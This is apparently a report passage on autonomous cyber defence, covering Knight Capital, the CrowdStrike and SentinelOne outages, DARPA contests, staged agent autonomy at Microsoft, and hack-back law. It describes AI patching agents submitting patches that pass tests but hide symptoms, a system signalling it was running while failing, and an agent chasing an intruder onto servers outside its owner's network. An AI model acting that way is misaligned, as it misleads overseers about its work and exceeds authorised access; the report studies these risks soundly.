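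The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could halt trading. The unwanted holdings came to about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares Knight had bought and those it owed. At that morning's average pace, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. Even a working limit of $200 million would have stopped the software in about 80 seconds. The loss would then have been around $14 million, if it grew in proportion to the holdings.

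Such a limit could have worked without anyone identifying Power Peg or the faulty server. Staff looked for the cause while the software was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule, which the agency adopted in November 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and keep the firm within preset financial limits. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called the first enforcement action under the rule. Knight already had an automatic shutdown, but only for some strategies of one trading group. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally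 used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send mistaken orders.

Knight's case also shows that a gradual rollout only reveals a fault if the faulty part runs in an early stage. Knight had installed the new code on a few servers at a time over several days. But the exchange's programme didn't start until 1 August, so the earlier stages probably never used the switch that caused the trouble.

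### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's software caused a much larger outage without making any decision about an attack. The company protects a computer with a program called a sensor, which it updated in two ways. New versions of the sensor went through extensive testing and a gradual release. Customers could also keep chosen machines one or two versions behind, so any fault would show up elsewhere first. The second kind, Rapid Response Content, gave the sensor new patterns of suspicious behaviour to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it was meant to respond to new threats "at operational speed". Customers' version settings didn't apply to these updates.

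A hospital could therefore hold back new sensor versions on its prescription server and still receive a rapid update at the same time as everyone else. McAfee's faulty 2010 update had also spread through a channel built to deliver new protection quickly.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rapid update that made the sensor check a 21st piece of information about certain Windows activity, but the sensor supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the sensor tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor and block more activity but an error can crash the whole machine.

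Several tests had missed the mismatch since February. Earlier updates accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor did not need to read it. An automatic checker examined the July update but was designed on the assumption that all 21 values would be present. CrowdStrike released the update partly because four earlier ones of the same type had caused no trouble. This resembles the analyst who approves a wrongful lockout because the last two hundred were right, except that CrowdStrike was trusting checking software.

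The company withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows machines. This was less than 1% of the total, but many of the affected machines belonged to organisations that run essential services. If the crashes were spread evenly over the 78 minutes, about 109,000 machines crashed each minute.

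Withdrawing the update protected machines that hadn't received it but didn't repair the others. Microsoft published instructions and scripts for fixing those by hand. By the evening of 29 July, the number of sensors online was about 99% of its level before the update, which is within the normal weekly variation. The recovery took ten days, roughly 190 times as long as the withdrawal. It would have helped a great deal if CrowdStrike had decided to withdraw the update within the first few minutes, but most of the harm came from machines that had already crashed.

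The useful part of customer control is the delay. A hospital that waited three hours before installing each rapid update would have avoided the faulty one, because CrowdStrike had withdrawn it by then. Requiring approval alone would not have protected most hospitals, because their IT staff had no way to notice that a 21st value was missing and most would have clicked "approve".

The delay leaves machines unprotected against new attacks for longer. Three hours would be far too long against a worm as fast as SQL Slammer. But the July update was meant to gather information about possible new techniques, so getting it early probably helped little. A seller could keep a fast channel for proven emergencies and send everything else more slowly. It would have to enforce the distinction strictly, because every update seems urgent to the people who wrote it.

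CrowdStrike has added several controls of this kind. Its vice president Adam Meyers told Congress that rapid content now goes out "gradually across increasing rings of deployment", SecurityWeek reported. Each ring is a larger group of machines than the last, and the company watches each ring for problems before moving to the next. If the first ring had held 1% of the machines affected in July, the same fault would have hit about 85,000 of them. Unlike Knight's rollout, the first ring would probably have exposed the fault quickly, because machines crashed the next time the relevant Windows activity occurred.

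CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes further changes in response to the outage, which give people more control and also add more automation. Customers can set different schedules for test machines, ordinary workstations and critical systems, or hold a machine on one version of the content. A sensor can also detect repeated crashes on its machine and switch it to a safe mode "without human intervention".

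These measures could create new weaknesses. A customer who holds a server on an old version and forgets about it will miss newer protection. If safe mode weakens the sensor, an attacker may try to cause crashes deliberately. The list of controls comes from CrowdStrike, which has an interest in presenting them well, though customers can see and test the settings.

### How SentinelOne lost its console

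SentinelOne sells laptop protection that keeps working without a connection to the company. An accident on 29 May 2025 tested that design. SentinelOne was moving its systems to a new way of managing its network when someone created a new account, which triggered an old control program due for retirement (SentinelOne, 2025). The program compared the network's settings with its own records, wrongly flagged the settings as incorrect, and replaced the list of network routes with an empty one.

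| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13:37 | The program removes the routes |
| 13:50 | SentinelOne's engineers begin to receive alerts |
| 14:27 | They find that routes are missing |
| 20:05 | They confirm that they have restored all the routes by hand |
| 10:00 the next day | The system finishes processing the delayed data |

The engineers needed 50 minutes to identify the problem and more than five and a half hours to restore the routes. An approval step might have helped, because an engineer asked to replace a working list with an empty one would have had an obvious reason to refuse. A simple automatic rule, such as refusing any change that deletes more than a tenth of the routes at once, would have been at least as good.

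SentinelOne says that customers' machines stayed protected throughout the outage, which supports its decision to let software on each machine act without waiting for a person or a distant server. A product that needed approval from the console to block threats could not have blocked any until the evening. But customers couldn't log in to the console, and SentinelOne's managed response service lost its view of their machines, so the software was acting without the supervision it was supposed to have. If it had wrongly isolated a machine that afternoon, staff could not have used the console to release it.

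Before buying a product that acts alone, a company could disconnect the console during a trial and check whether staff can still stop the software and undo its actions.

### The outages of November 2026

A cluster of failures in mid-November 2026 has made this concern more pressing. Nield (2026), in *Plan for more disruption, not less*, called that week the worst for major outages in 13 years and said AI cyberattacks were not to blame. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter*, counted four major US systems that broke in six days and mentioned Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the country was "not under systemic attack".

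Microsoft's outage is the closest to the earlier cases. *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company traced it to a Windows defect several months old and to failures during recovery. It also reports concern about whether critical security alerts could still reach people. Many companies send such alerts through the email and messaging services their staff use for everything else. If those services fail, a night-shift analyst who is ready to stop a series of wrongful lockouts may never hear of them.

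Some of the other failures may have come from hurried repairs. *Fixes reportedly caused this week's outages*, a short summary of a radio programme, mentions testimony that blamed software patches for problems at banks, Outlook and the National Security Agency. This evidence is thin, but if it is right, it complicates the advice to rely on prevention, because companies now face pressure to install patches as quickly as CrowdStrike once sent out rapid updates. Hale (2026) reports in *You do increase the risk of something going wrong* that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that mass outages could become normal.

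These accounts are evidence of how faults spread and how hard recovery can be. None describes a security product that mistook innocent people for attackers, so they offer little basis for estimating how often an AI agent would lock out the wrong employee.

### An attacker does not pause

The comparison with markets is flawed because an intruder keeps working when a company pauses its own defences. When an exchange halts trading, buyers and sellers stop together, so neither can take advantage of the other. If a cap on lockouts stops the software for 15 minutes while the thief is in the payroll clerk's mailbox, the thief gains 15 minutes, about half the average breakout time that CrowdStrike reported for 2025.

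Exchanges can also undo some of the harm, as they did when they cancelled trades from 6 May, but once a thief has copied a file of bank details, nobody can take that information back. An attacker may also trip a cap on purpose, whereas most investors don't want to cause a halt.

How much these differences matter depends on what the software stops. Pausing an update is the easiest case. If a seller halts a rollout because machines in the first ring are crashing, the rest keep the protection they already had and the attacker gains little, so sellers have almost no excuse for leaving out this kind of circuit breaker. If CrowdStrike's system had halted the July update after one minute, about 109,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, assuming again that the crashes were evenly spread.

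Pausing containment is riskier than pausing trading, so the pause should be narrow, like the futures market's overnight limit. The software can leave existing lockouts in place and keep taking milder actions while it pages an analyst about the severe ones.

Isolating a laptop prevents both the employee and an intruder elsewhere on the network from using it until someone reconnects it. This gives sellers their strongest comparison with trading halts, since nobody asks traders to approve a halt beforehand. The comparison still fails if the intruder has already moved to another machine, or if isolating a machine by mistake is dangerous, as with a hospital's prescription server.

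The lesson about automatic stopping is therefore sound. A machine can stop in seconds, without a diagnosis, when a simple measure goes out of range, such as the value of its holdings or the number of accounts it has locked. Knight lost $460 million while its staff tried to find the cause before stopping.

Markets are a weaker guide to restarting. E-Mini trading resumed automatically after five seconds, and market-wide halts also end after a fixed time, which is reasonable when the pause itself may restore order. Waiting does not fix a stolen password or a faulty detection rule, so a security company has more reason than an exchange to leave the restart to people. Staff need to know beforehand who may decide, what they must check and how to return the system to its last working state. They should also restart in stages, releasing a few machines or lockouts first, because a mistaken diagnosis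 can spread the fault, as it did when Knight's staff removed the good code from seven servers.

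## What autonomous defence has done in contests and tests

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has held two contests in which each team built a system to find and repair software flaws. The rules barred teams from intervening once they had handed over their systems, whereas Knight's staff could at least try to stop their trading software after it went wrong.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

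Seven systems competed in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Each ran its own copies of the same network services, small programs that the organisers had written with flaws hidden inside. A system could attack its rivals' copies, replace its own copy with a patched one, or do nothing. The final ran for 96 rounds and used 82 services, usually about 15 at a time.

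Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they helped design. For each service in each round, a system earned

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation.

- Availability ran from 0 to 1, depending on whether the service still did everything it should and how much time and memory it used. The first 5% of extra time or memory cost nothing.
- Security was 2 if no rival's attack on the service succeeded in that round, and 1 if any did.
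- Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the system had successfully attacked through the same service.

A system that did everything right could earn 400 points, while one that did nothing still earned 200 in a round without a break-in and 100 in a round with one. Because the scoring formula multiplied its terms, a perfectly secure service that didn't work earned zero. A service also earned zero in the round when its owner installed a patch, because the organisers took it offline and let rivals study the new version.

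Patching could therefore lower a score. If a service has ten rounds left and its owner isn't attacking anyone through it, the owner earns 2,000 points without a patch, minus 100 for each round in which a rival breaks in. With a patch that stops every attack, the owner loses the first round's points and then earns 200 points a round, multiplied by the service's remaining availability.

| Choice | Rival would break in during 3 of 10 rounds | Rival would break in during all 10 |
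|---|---|---|
| No patch | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| Patch that doesn't slow the service | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Patch that cuts availability to 0.8 | 1,440 | 1,440 |

In the first column, a team loses 300 points to the attack and 560 to the slow patch, 200 of them from the round offline. The slow patch is worth installing only if the rival would break in during at least six of the ten rounds. If the patch cut availability to 0.5, it would do as much harm in every later round as a successful attack. Patching also kept the attacker from gaining up to 33 points a round from each victim, but that doesn't change the comparison much.

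The competitors broke into only 20 of the 82 services. One system patched nearly all of its services, attacked or not, and another patched about half. Price and colleagues conclude that patching only after a successful attack would have scored better. That strategy suits the game, where the defender lost 100 points for a break-in and the next round started afresh, but a company that waits for a successful theft before repairing a flaw will already have lost the files.

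### Almost as good as doing nothing

DARPA published the scores for every round, and fuzyll (2016), in *The Only Winning Move*, used them to estimate that an inactive system would have earned 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000. The winner, Mayhem, earned 270,042.

Mayhem won the 2016 contest even though it received the game's data too slowly to do anything in about the last 30 rounds. It finished 11,542 points ahead of a hypothetical system that did nothing, and fuzyll's table shows that it gained 11,452 of those points in rounds 7 to 26. In the other rounds, it did about as well as the inactive system would have.

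Other systems did worse because they damaged themselves. Computerworld reported that Raytheon's entry, Rubeus, slowed down after issuing a patch. In its worst round, possibly the same incident, Rubeus earned 744 points when an inactive system would have earned 2,800. The builders of one system had removed the code that reacted to poor availability at the last minute before the contest, so it kept a replacement that had stopped working. Another system checked availability but sometimes withdrew a good patch because a different service on the same machine was using up the processor.

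The inactive system's score may be too high, as fuzyll acknowledges. Some attacks may have failed only because every rival had already patched, and would have worked against a system that never patched. The analysis didn't check for this. The attackers of 2016 were also weak by today's standards. If rivals had broken into every service in every round, doing nothing would have earned half the points of a perfect defence that made no attacks, and patching would have been worth far more.

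### How Mayhem chose its patches

Mayhem came from ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018), by the company's chief executive, describes how Mayhem made its decisions. When Mayhem received a program, it generated tests of the program's normal behaviour and then produced several candidate replacements. Some had general protections that make many kinds of attack harder, and others had an extra check where Mayhem had found a flaw. It ran the tests on each candidate to see whether any function had stopped working and how much the program had slowed down.

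Mayhem's last step was to decide whether to install a patch. If the patch added more than 5% overhead, Mayhem might keep the flawed original unless it had inferred that someone was attacking. This rule is another form of the threshold for acting at once. Suspicion of an attack raises the probability *p*, while the slowdown and the lost round make up *C*, the harm from acting needlessly.

Mayhem had an advantage that no security operations centre has, because the contest rules specified exactly how much an offline service or a break-in would lower its score. ForAllSecure's own account, *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense*, points out that a company could secure its network with wire-cutters if uptime didn't matter. A hospital would have to estimate the harm from an hour without its prescription server before an agent could weigh that outage against the risk of a break-in.

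After winning the Cyber Grand Challenge, Mayhem played against 14 human teams in the annual hacking contest at the DEF CON conference and came last, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555. It was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. Brumley recalls that Mayhem took a fraction of a second to exploit one flaw that the human experts suspected but couldn't exploit. DARPA (2016) called the Cyber Grand Challenge a "clear proof of principle" for defence at machine speed, which is fair if it isn't read as a claim that the defence was good.

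The systems also faced tricks that a business might meet. One team added a fake flaw to its patched programs, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Multiple teams hid back doors in their patches in case a rival copied them. No rival did, but a defender that automatically installed someone else's patch could have let an attacker in.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

Nine years later, DARPA held another contest, this time with language models and real software. Seven systems competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. They examined widely used open-source programs such as curl, which transfers data, and Wireshark, which inspects network traffic. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, says the rules prohibited human interaction. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, but the systems could also find real ones that nobody knew about.

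Counts of the results come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later study by competitors and organisers.

| | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws, out of 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Real flaws, DARPA's count | 18 | 11 |
| Real flaws, count by Zhang and colleagues | 25 | 12 |

Together, the seven systems found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semi-final a year earlier. A company that installed only one of them should expect lower rates. Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

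DARPA puts the cost per task in the contest, AIxCC, at about $152. A task could be a patch, a proof that a flaw exists, a verdict on somebody else's report, or a bundle linking these. The organisers' slides give total spending of $359,000 on computing and language models, which works out to about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws that DARPA counts as patched. This overstates what one customer would pay, since seven systems were duplicating one another's work, but it is a better guide than $152 to the cost of a finished repair in the final.

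### What a bad patch cost

A correct patch earned between 3 and 6 points, depending on how soon it arrived, and a proof of a flaw earned 1 or 2. The organisers then reduced each system's total on a piece of software according to the share of its submissions that were wrong. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%.

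The accuracy penalty was still enough to move Trail of Bits into second place ahead of Theori, a South Korean and American team. Theori had more points before the penalty, but only 31.7% of its patches were correct. It lost 16.3 points to the penalty while Trail of Bits lost 0.6, so Theori finished 8.7 points behind, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

A business would penalise wrong repairs much more heavily than the contest did. No hospital would rate a security product 94% as good as a perfect one if half of its repairs to the hospital's systems were wrong. The contest could use a mild penalty because nobody depended on the patched programs. The 2016 rules were closer to business conditions, since a bad patch took down a service that the system was supposed to keep running.

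Some wrong patches are also difficult to notice. Zhang and colleagues gave the same flaws to two simpler patching agents, one of them Anthropic's Claude Code, and had experts examine the patches that passed every automatic test. The experts found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%) were wrong. One patch stopped a crash in an image program but gave edges the wrong colour. Another hid the symptom without fixing the fault, by putting an arbitrary limit on a loop that should have ended by itself. The two most successful teams in the contest did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong.

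The agents used models from early 2025, and current ones would surely make fewer such mistakes. But the experiment also shows how long careful human review takes. Checking each agent's patches took about one person-week, or roughly 45 minutes per patch. An analyst who only glanced at the patches before approving them would probably have accepted most of the 46 wrong ones, since they had passed every test.

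A second automatic check may be the more practical safeguard. Shellphish, which submitted no wrong patches, tested each patched program with random inputs for five minutes before submitting the patch. The team came fifth, partly because it submitted fewer patches and had trouble with its own system, so its record doesn't prove that the check catches every wrong patch.

### Systems that stopped working

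Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the winner and the other teams to stability, meaning whether a system kept running for the full 143 hours, rather than to skill at finding or repairing flaws. Team Atlanta was active throughout, while Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on and then almost stopped scoring.

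The likely cause was a lack of disk space. Wireshark is so large that preparing it for testing took about a terabyte, enough to crash a system that didn't manage its disks carefully. Lacrosse, which placed seventh, ran out of memory on the machine that handed out its work and never recovered. Another team's system lost most of its patching points because of a bug in the code that submitted patches. Even the winner failed on every challenge based on one Java program while still signalling that it was running.

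Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only basic techniques could have finished in the top three if it had applied them reliably. An engineer with access could probably have cleared the full disk in minutes, but the rules kept the engineers out.

Silent failure matters more for unattended defence than the contest scores suggest. Users complain when they are wrongly locked out, but when a product silently stops working, nobody complains until an attack succeeds. Team Atlanta's failure shows that a regular "I'm running" signal isn't enough to reveal the problem. A company could instead run a harmless test attack every day and have someone paged if the product doesn't respond.

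### What became of the systems

All seven teams released their code, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the systems were still largely unusable for anyone else. They depended on the contest's cloud infrastructure, where each team could use up to $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credit. Chin and colleagues built a framework that lets people run parts of the systems on ordinary machines. After they moved the winning system to this framework, it found 10 new bugs in 8 projects.

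In April, Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, was adopting the framework. OpenSSF now hosts a second system from the contest. Teams have found bugs in the Linux kernel and in CUPS, a widely used printing system, according to OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), which also discusses how to bring AI findings to the volunteers who maintain such software. Systems in the contest submitted patches to a scoring program, but in ordinary use someone responsible for the code has to agree to each patch.

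Mayhem, which had once decided for itself when to patch, also moved towards working with people. Brumley said it was now meant to assist human experts, not replace them. The US Air Force, Navy and Army adopted it, and SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon* reports a $45 million contract to extend its use in finding bugs in military software.

The AI laboratories' own repair products also relied on people to approve patches when they launched. When Google DeepMind announced CodeMender in October 2025, it said its researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project. OpenAI's Aardvark, announced the same month, attached a proposed patch to each flaw for a person to review and apply with one click. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude Code Security would apply nothing without a developer's approval.

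These companies had a strong commercial reason to advertise full autonomy if they thought customers wanted it. But requiring a person to approve patches adds little risk or work, because many flaws have been in the code for years and programmers already review one another's changes. When a thief is reading the payroll clerk's email at 3:11 a.m., an hour's delay is more dangerous, and there is no comparable routine of review. The companies' caution about patches is therefore weak evidence against automatic lockouts.

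### Agents trained on simulated networks

The CAGE challenges, run by defence researchers from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, come closer to the work of a security operations centre (SOC) than contests in finding and repairing flaws do. In the second challenge, held in 2022, an agent defended a simulated network of 13 machines against a scripted intruder. At each step it could examine a machine, set up a decoy, remove malicious software or restore a machine from a clean copy.

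The agent lost 0.1 points for every step in which the intruder fully controlled an ordinary user's machine, 1 point for every such step on a server, and 10 points whenever the intruder disrupted the most important server. It also lost 1 point for restoring a machine, because this interrupted whoever was using it. Counting only the points lost on that machine, restoring a user's machine was worthwhile only if the intruder would otherwise have kept it for more than ten steps, but the intruder could also use it to reach the servers, which made acting early more attractive.

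Most serious entries used reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays a game many times and gradually favours the actions that score well. Cardiff University's winning entry used the intruder's first moves to identify which of the contest's scripted attackers it faced, then switched to a strategy trained against that one. This was clever, but a working network differs from the simulation because real intruders don't come from a list of two or three and can change their methods when something stops working.

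The simulation also leaves out complications found in real companies, such as a payroll clerk working from a hotel, a program that needs an old version of Java, or a merger that makes one night's lockout cost $2 million. An agent can play thousands of games in the simulation because its mistakes do no harm there, but a company can't let it learn on the real network by locking out thousands of employees.

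Some defenders may have to accept these gaps. A NATO research group led by Alexander Kott and Paul Théron designed an autonomous cyber-defence agent for military equipment on a battlefield, where an enemy may cut communications. The agent observes its surroundings, plans, acts, learns and, where possible, cooperates with other agents. It may have to delete or quarantine software without human approval, but the design allows such destructive actions only on the computer where the agent runs, and only under rules people set beforehand.

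The argument for autonomy is much stronger where radio links can be jammed than in most companies, because nobody can approve an action over a jammed link. It also applies to a ship at sea or a remote pumping station that loses its connection, but less easily to an office with a working telephone. Restricting each agent to one machine is useful anywhere, because it limits the damage the agent can do.

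### A field result from Microsoft's network

Published results from live systems are rare. The most substantial is in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), which deals with faults rather than attackers. Malik works on the network behind Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where AI agents diagnose and repair routers, switches and other equipment.

One agent classifies the incident, a second plans the repair, a third carries it out and a fourth checks the result. Before acting, the software works out which customers a mistake would affect and whether there is enough spare equipment to cover for the device being repaired. If too many customers are at risk, it hands the case to a person. It saves the device's settings before the repair and restores them if the repair makes things worse.

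The agents gain autonomy in stages. They first give advice, then act with approval, then act alone while people review the results afterwards, and finally act without human involvement for approved kinds of incident. Moving to the next stage depends on an agent's success rate, how often it acts needlessly and how often people overrule it. If it fails too often on one kind of incident, it automatically loses autonomy for that kind but keeps it for others.

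Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood incidents without people, in minutes instead of hours. They act needlessly in less than 5% of cases, and none of these mistakes had an effect that customers could see. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents, so readers can't tell how much evidence supports the claim about customers. The 90% figure covers only the kinds of fault that the agents handle best, and people still deal with unfamiliar ones.

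Even so, this network has millions of customers, and the result is serious evidence against the claim that unattended software can't be trusted with production systems. The safeguards limited the harm from mistakes. A needless repair to one router does little harm when another router can take over its traffic, but no one else can take over the payroll clerk's account.

The bigger difference is that an intruder, unlike a broken router, can try to deceive the software. An intruder who learned that the software reverses any action followed by worse performance could slow the network whenever the software isolated a machine, and the software would then automatically release it. For security, automatic reversal therefore needs evidence that an intruder can't produce, rather than a decline in performance.

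### Why attacking agents have more freedom

Researchers give attacking agents far more independence than defending agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) classified 47 offensive and 35 defensive systems from the research literature by how much each could do alone.

| | Offensive | Defensive |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends only | 0 | 5 |
| Assists a human operator | 3 | 15 |
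| Does part of the work alone, with approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| Does the whole job with little or no human involvement | 39 | 5 |

By this count, 17% of the offensive systems and 86% of the defensive ones keep some form of human approval. But the survey assumed that every system below the top level has such approval, rather than measuring it separately. The systems are mostly research prototypes, so the figures don't show what companies have installed. A defensive system can also reach the top level without touching a network, for example if it only analyses threat reports.

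Shahriar and colleagues give somewhat inconsistent reasons for the difference. They call it a deliberate choice "rather than a capability gap" in one place, but elsewhere they say it reflects both technical capability and acceptable risk. The second explanation seems more likely. The survey found 52 papers on agents that discover flaws but only 6 on agents that respond to incidents, so researchers have had much less practice building the latter.

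Attackers use fast agents while defenders wait for signatures, but defenders have much more to lose from a mistake. Most of what the agent tried at Hugging Face failed, and the failures barely set it back. In the formula for acting at once, *C* is close to zero for an attacker, so nearly any chance of success justifies trying. A defensive agent that was wrong as often would shut down the company it was protecting. Researchers also usually test offensive agents in isolated practice networks, where a mistake can't hurt a bystander.

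The extra caution is mostly a fair response to the damage errors can do, at least for actions such as isolating a server. It becomes a handicap when a company applies it to every action, including brief blocks and searches for evidence, where a mistake harms almost nobody.

The contests also had a way of checking answers that a SOC often lacks. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a system could prove a flaw by producing an input that crashed the program, then rerun that input to test the patch. This caught many bad patches, but not all. A SOC has no equivalent input that would prove a payroll clerk's login came from a thief. Systems in the contest also had to judge other tools' reports, some of which were false. The two that relied on a language model's verdict and gave full results got 10 and 9 right out of 13.

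A business could therefore start by letting software work unattended on tasks whose results can be reliably tested, such as confirming that a flaw is real and preparing a patch that blocks the attack. Installing the patch on a live server is a separate decision, because the server may be needed that night. Neither DARPA contest measured wrongful account lockouts, so a company needs other evidence before automating them, mainly how often the software has been right about the company's own accounts and how quickly staff can reopen one.

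## Striking back and the risk of escalation

Security software that acts on somebody else's computer can harm people who never agreed to it, and some of them may be able to retaliate. When the software acts only on the buyer's own systems, a mistake such as locking out a payroll clerk mostly harms the buyer.

### Three places to respond

A company can respond on its own systems, on systems that third parties own or share, or on the attacker's systems. Breaking into an attacker's systems in response is usually called hacking back. In the payroll case, the company could disable the clerk's account, ask a mail provider to close the mailbox that receives the forwarded messages, or break into the thief's laptop and delete the stolen bank details.

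Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026), in *Cyber Offense*, and Aspen Digital, in *So You Want to Hack Back*, sort such tactics by their legality in the United States and broadly agree.

| Where the response acts | Examples | Legal for a private company? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own systems | Disabling an account; isolating a laptop; planting decoy files that raise an alarm when someone opens them | Generally yes |
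| Third-party or shared systems | Repairing a stranger's hacked server; seizing a web address | With the owner's consent or a court order |
| The attacker's systems | Deleting stolen files; flooding a server with traffic; planting malware | Probably not, unless the government authorises it |

Most commercial products act only on the customer's or the seller's own systems, not on the computer an attack comes from. Sevii and Microsoft isolate the customer's machines, Blackpoint suspends the customer's accounts, and Cloudflare drops junk traffic on its own network. These actions can still hurt outsiders, such as by blocking an internet address that a whole office shares, but people blocked this way are more likely to complain than to attack.

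An AI agent may not always recognise where its owner's network ends. Raghavan and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to scan a company's machines and act against intruders. If it follows an intruder to a rented server outside the company's network, then scans that server and acts against the intruder there, it may break the law.

Decoy files can also cross the boundary. Some contain a beacon, a hidden signal that reports where the file is after a thief copies it. John Carlin, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*, considers this a "grayer area" if the beacon does nothing else. A booby-trapped file goes further and wipes the computer that opens it, with no human involved at that moment. Aspen Digital considers this probably illegal, even though the file's owner could argue that the thief carried the trap away.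 The trap could also wipe a bystander's computer if the thief stored the file there.

### The worm that tried to help

On 11 August 2003, a worm called Blaster began spreading through a flaw in Windows. A week later, someone released a second worm, Welchia, also known as Nachi. Redmond Channel Partner's *White Hat Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (2003) explains that Welchia used the same flaw to enter a machine, removed Blaster if it was there, and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It did all this without the computer owners' permission.

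While repairing machines, Welchia could crash a service on those running Windows 2000, and it installed a file-transfer server that made every infected machine less secure. Its search for new machines caused even more trouble. It sent a short message called a ping to one address after another to see which would answer. According to slides from the network operators' group NANOG, it targeted blocks of 65,535 addresses close to its host. A hundred infected machines each working through one block would send about 6.5 million pings, mostly to nearby networks.

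By 19 August, several universities had reported heavy ping traffic, and *Urgent* (Pearson, 2003) warned of "serious network degradation". Some universities temporarily blocked all pings. According to the trade blog Smarter MSP, the traffic also shut down the US Navy's unclassified computer system, interrupting email and internet access.

Welchia's author programmed the worm to delete itself after a set date. Van Dussen (2004), in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, estimated that people had cleaned only 20–30% of infected machines, and that most of the rest lost the worm when they restarted after 1 January 2004. The expiry date therefore seems to have removed the worm from more machines than the clean-up effort did.

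Welchia targeted machines with a real flaw and still caused congestion, so identifying targets more accurately would not have prevented the harm. A seller that repairs its customers' machines has their permission and can test the repair on a few machines first, whereas Welchia's author had no permission and apparently could not recall the worm.

### MonsterMind

Automatic retaliation raises further problems. In August 2014, *Wired* magazine published interviews in which Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), described an NSA programme called MonsterMind. He said it would watch internet traffic for signs of a foreign cyberattack and block the attack before it entered the country. *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014) quotes the magazine as saying that MonsterMind would then "automatically fire back, with no human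 involvement."

Snowden was troubled by automated retaliation because attackers often route their traffic through innocent countries and can fake its source. In an example that SecurityWeek quotes, someone in China makes an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States strikes back at a Russian target.

It is uncertain how much of MonsterMind ever existed. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* described it as a plan, citing the interviews. *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously* (Zetter, 2014) reported that the NSA was developing it and that it *could* be used for retaliatory strikes. *Wired* had reviewed some leaked documents, but these reports don't make clear whether the documents covered the retaliation or only the blocking. The reports also don't show that the NSA finished the system or used it against anyone.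 MonsterMind illustrates the danger of automatic strikes, but it provides no evidence of how often they would go wrong.

### Would an automatic strike start a fight?

The argument for expecting automatic strikes to cause escalation is that attacks come through other people's machines, and identifying the attacker takes longer than an automatic response. Some strikes will therefore hit the wrong party, and that party may respond. If its defences are automatic too, the two systems could exchange many strikes before anyone notices.

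There is good evidence that striking back could hit other people's machines. Raghavan and colleagues write that sophisticated attackers routinely work through hacked company servers, cloud services, university networks and personal devices. The traffic in the Hugging Face intrusion also came through a third party. Even a server the attacker rents can share a physical computer with strangers' servers, so a strike might take those down too.

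Software can detect attacks accurately and still strike back at the wrong machine. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 99% of the attacks it detects are real, but attackers own only a quarter of the machines those attacks come from. A strike at the visible source would then hit the attacker's own machine only about 25% of the time.

The threshold for acting at once would also be much higher for striking back than for a lockout. Once the company has blocked the traffic, an immediate strike can prevent only the remaining loss, say $20,000. If hitting a bystander costs $500,000, the threshold is 500,000 / 520,000, or 96%. The company should block the traffic at once but not strike until it knows far more about the source.

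How long it takes to trace an attack depends on what the company needs to know. Software can immediately read the traffic's source address, though the sender may have faked it. Finding out who controls the machine may take days if another company holds the records. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that distinguishing state hackers from criminals could take months of intelligence work. Motives can be just as hard to guess. The Hugging Face attack turned out to come from a laboratory's own test. Better AI could speed up the analysis, but it couldn't make a hosting company hand over its records within seconds.

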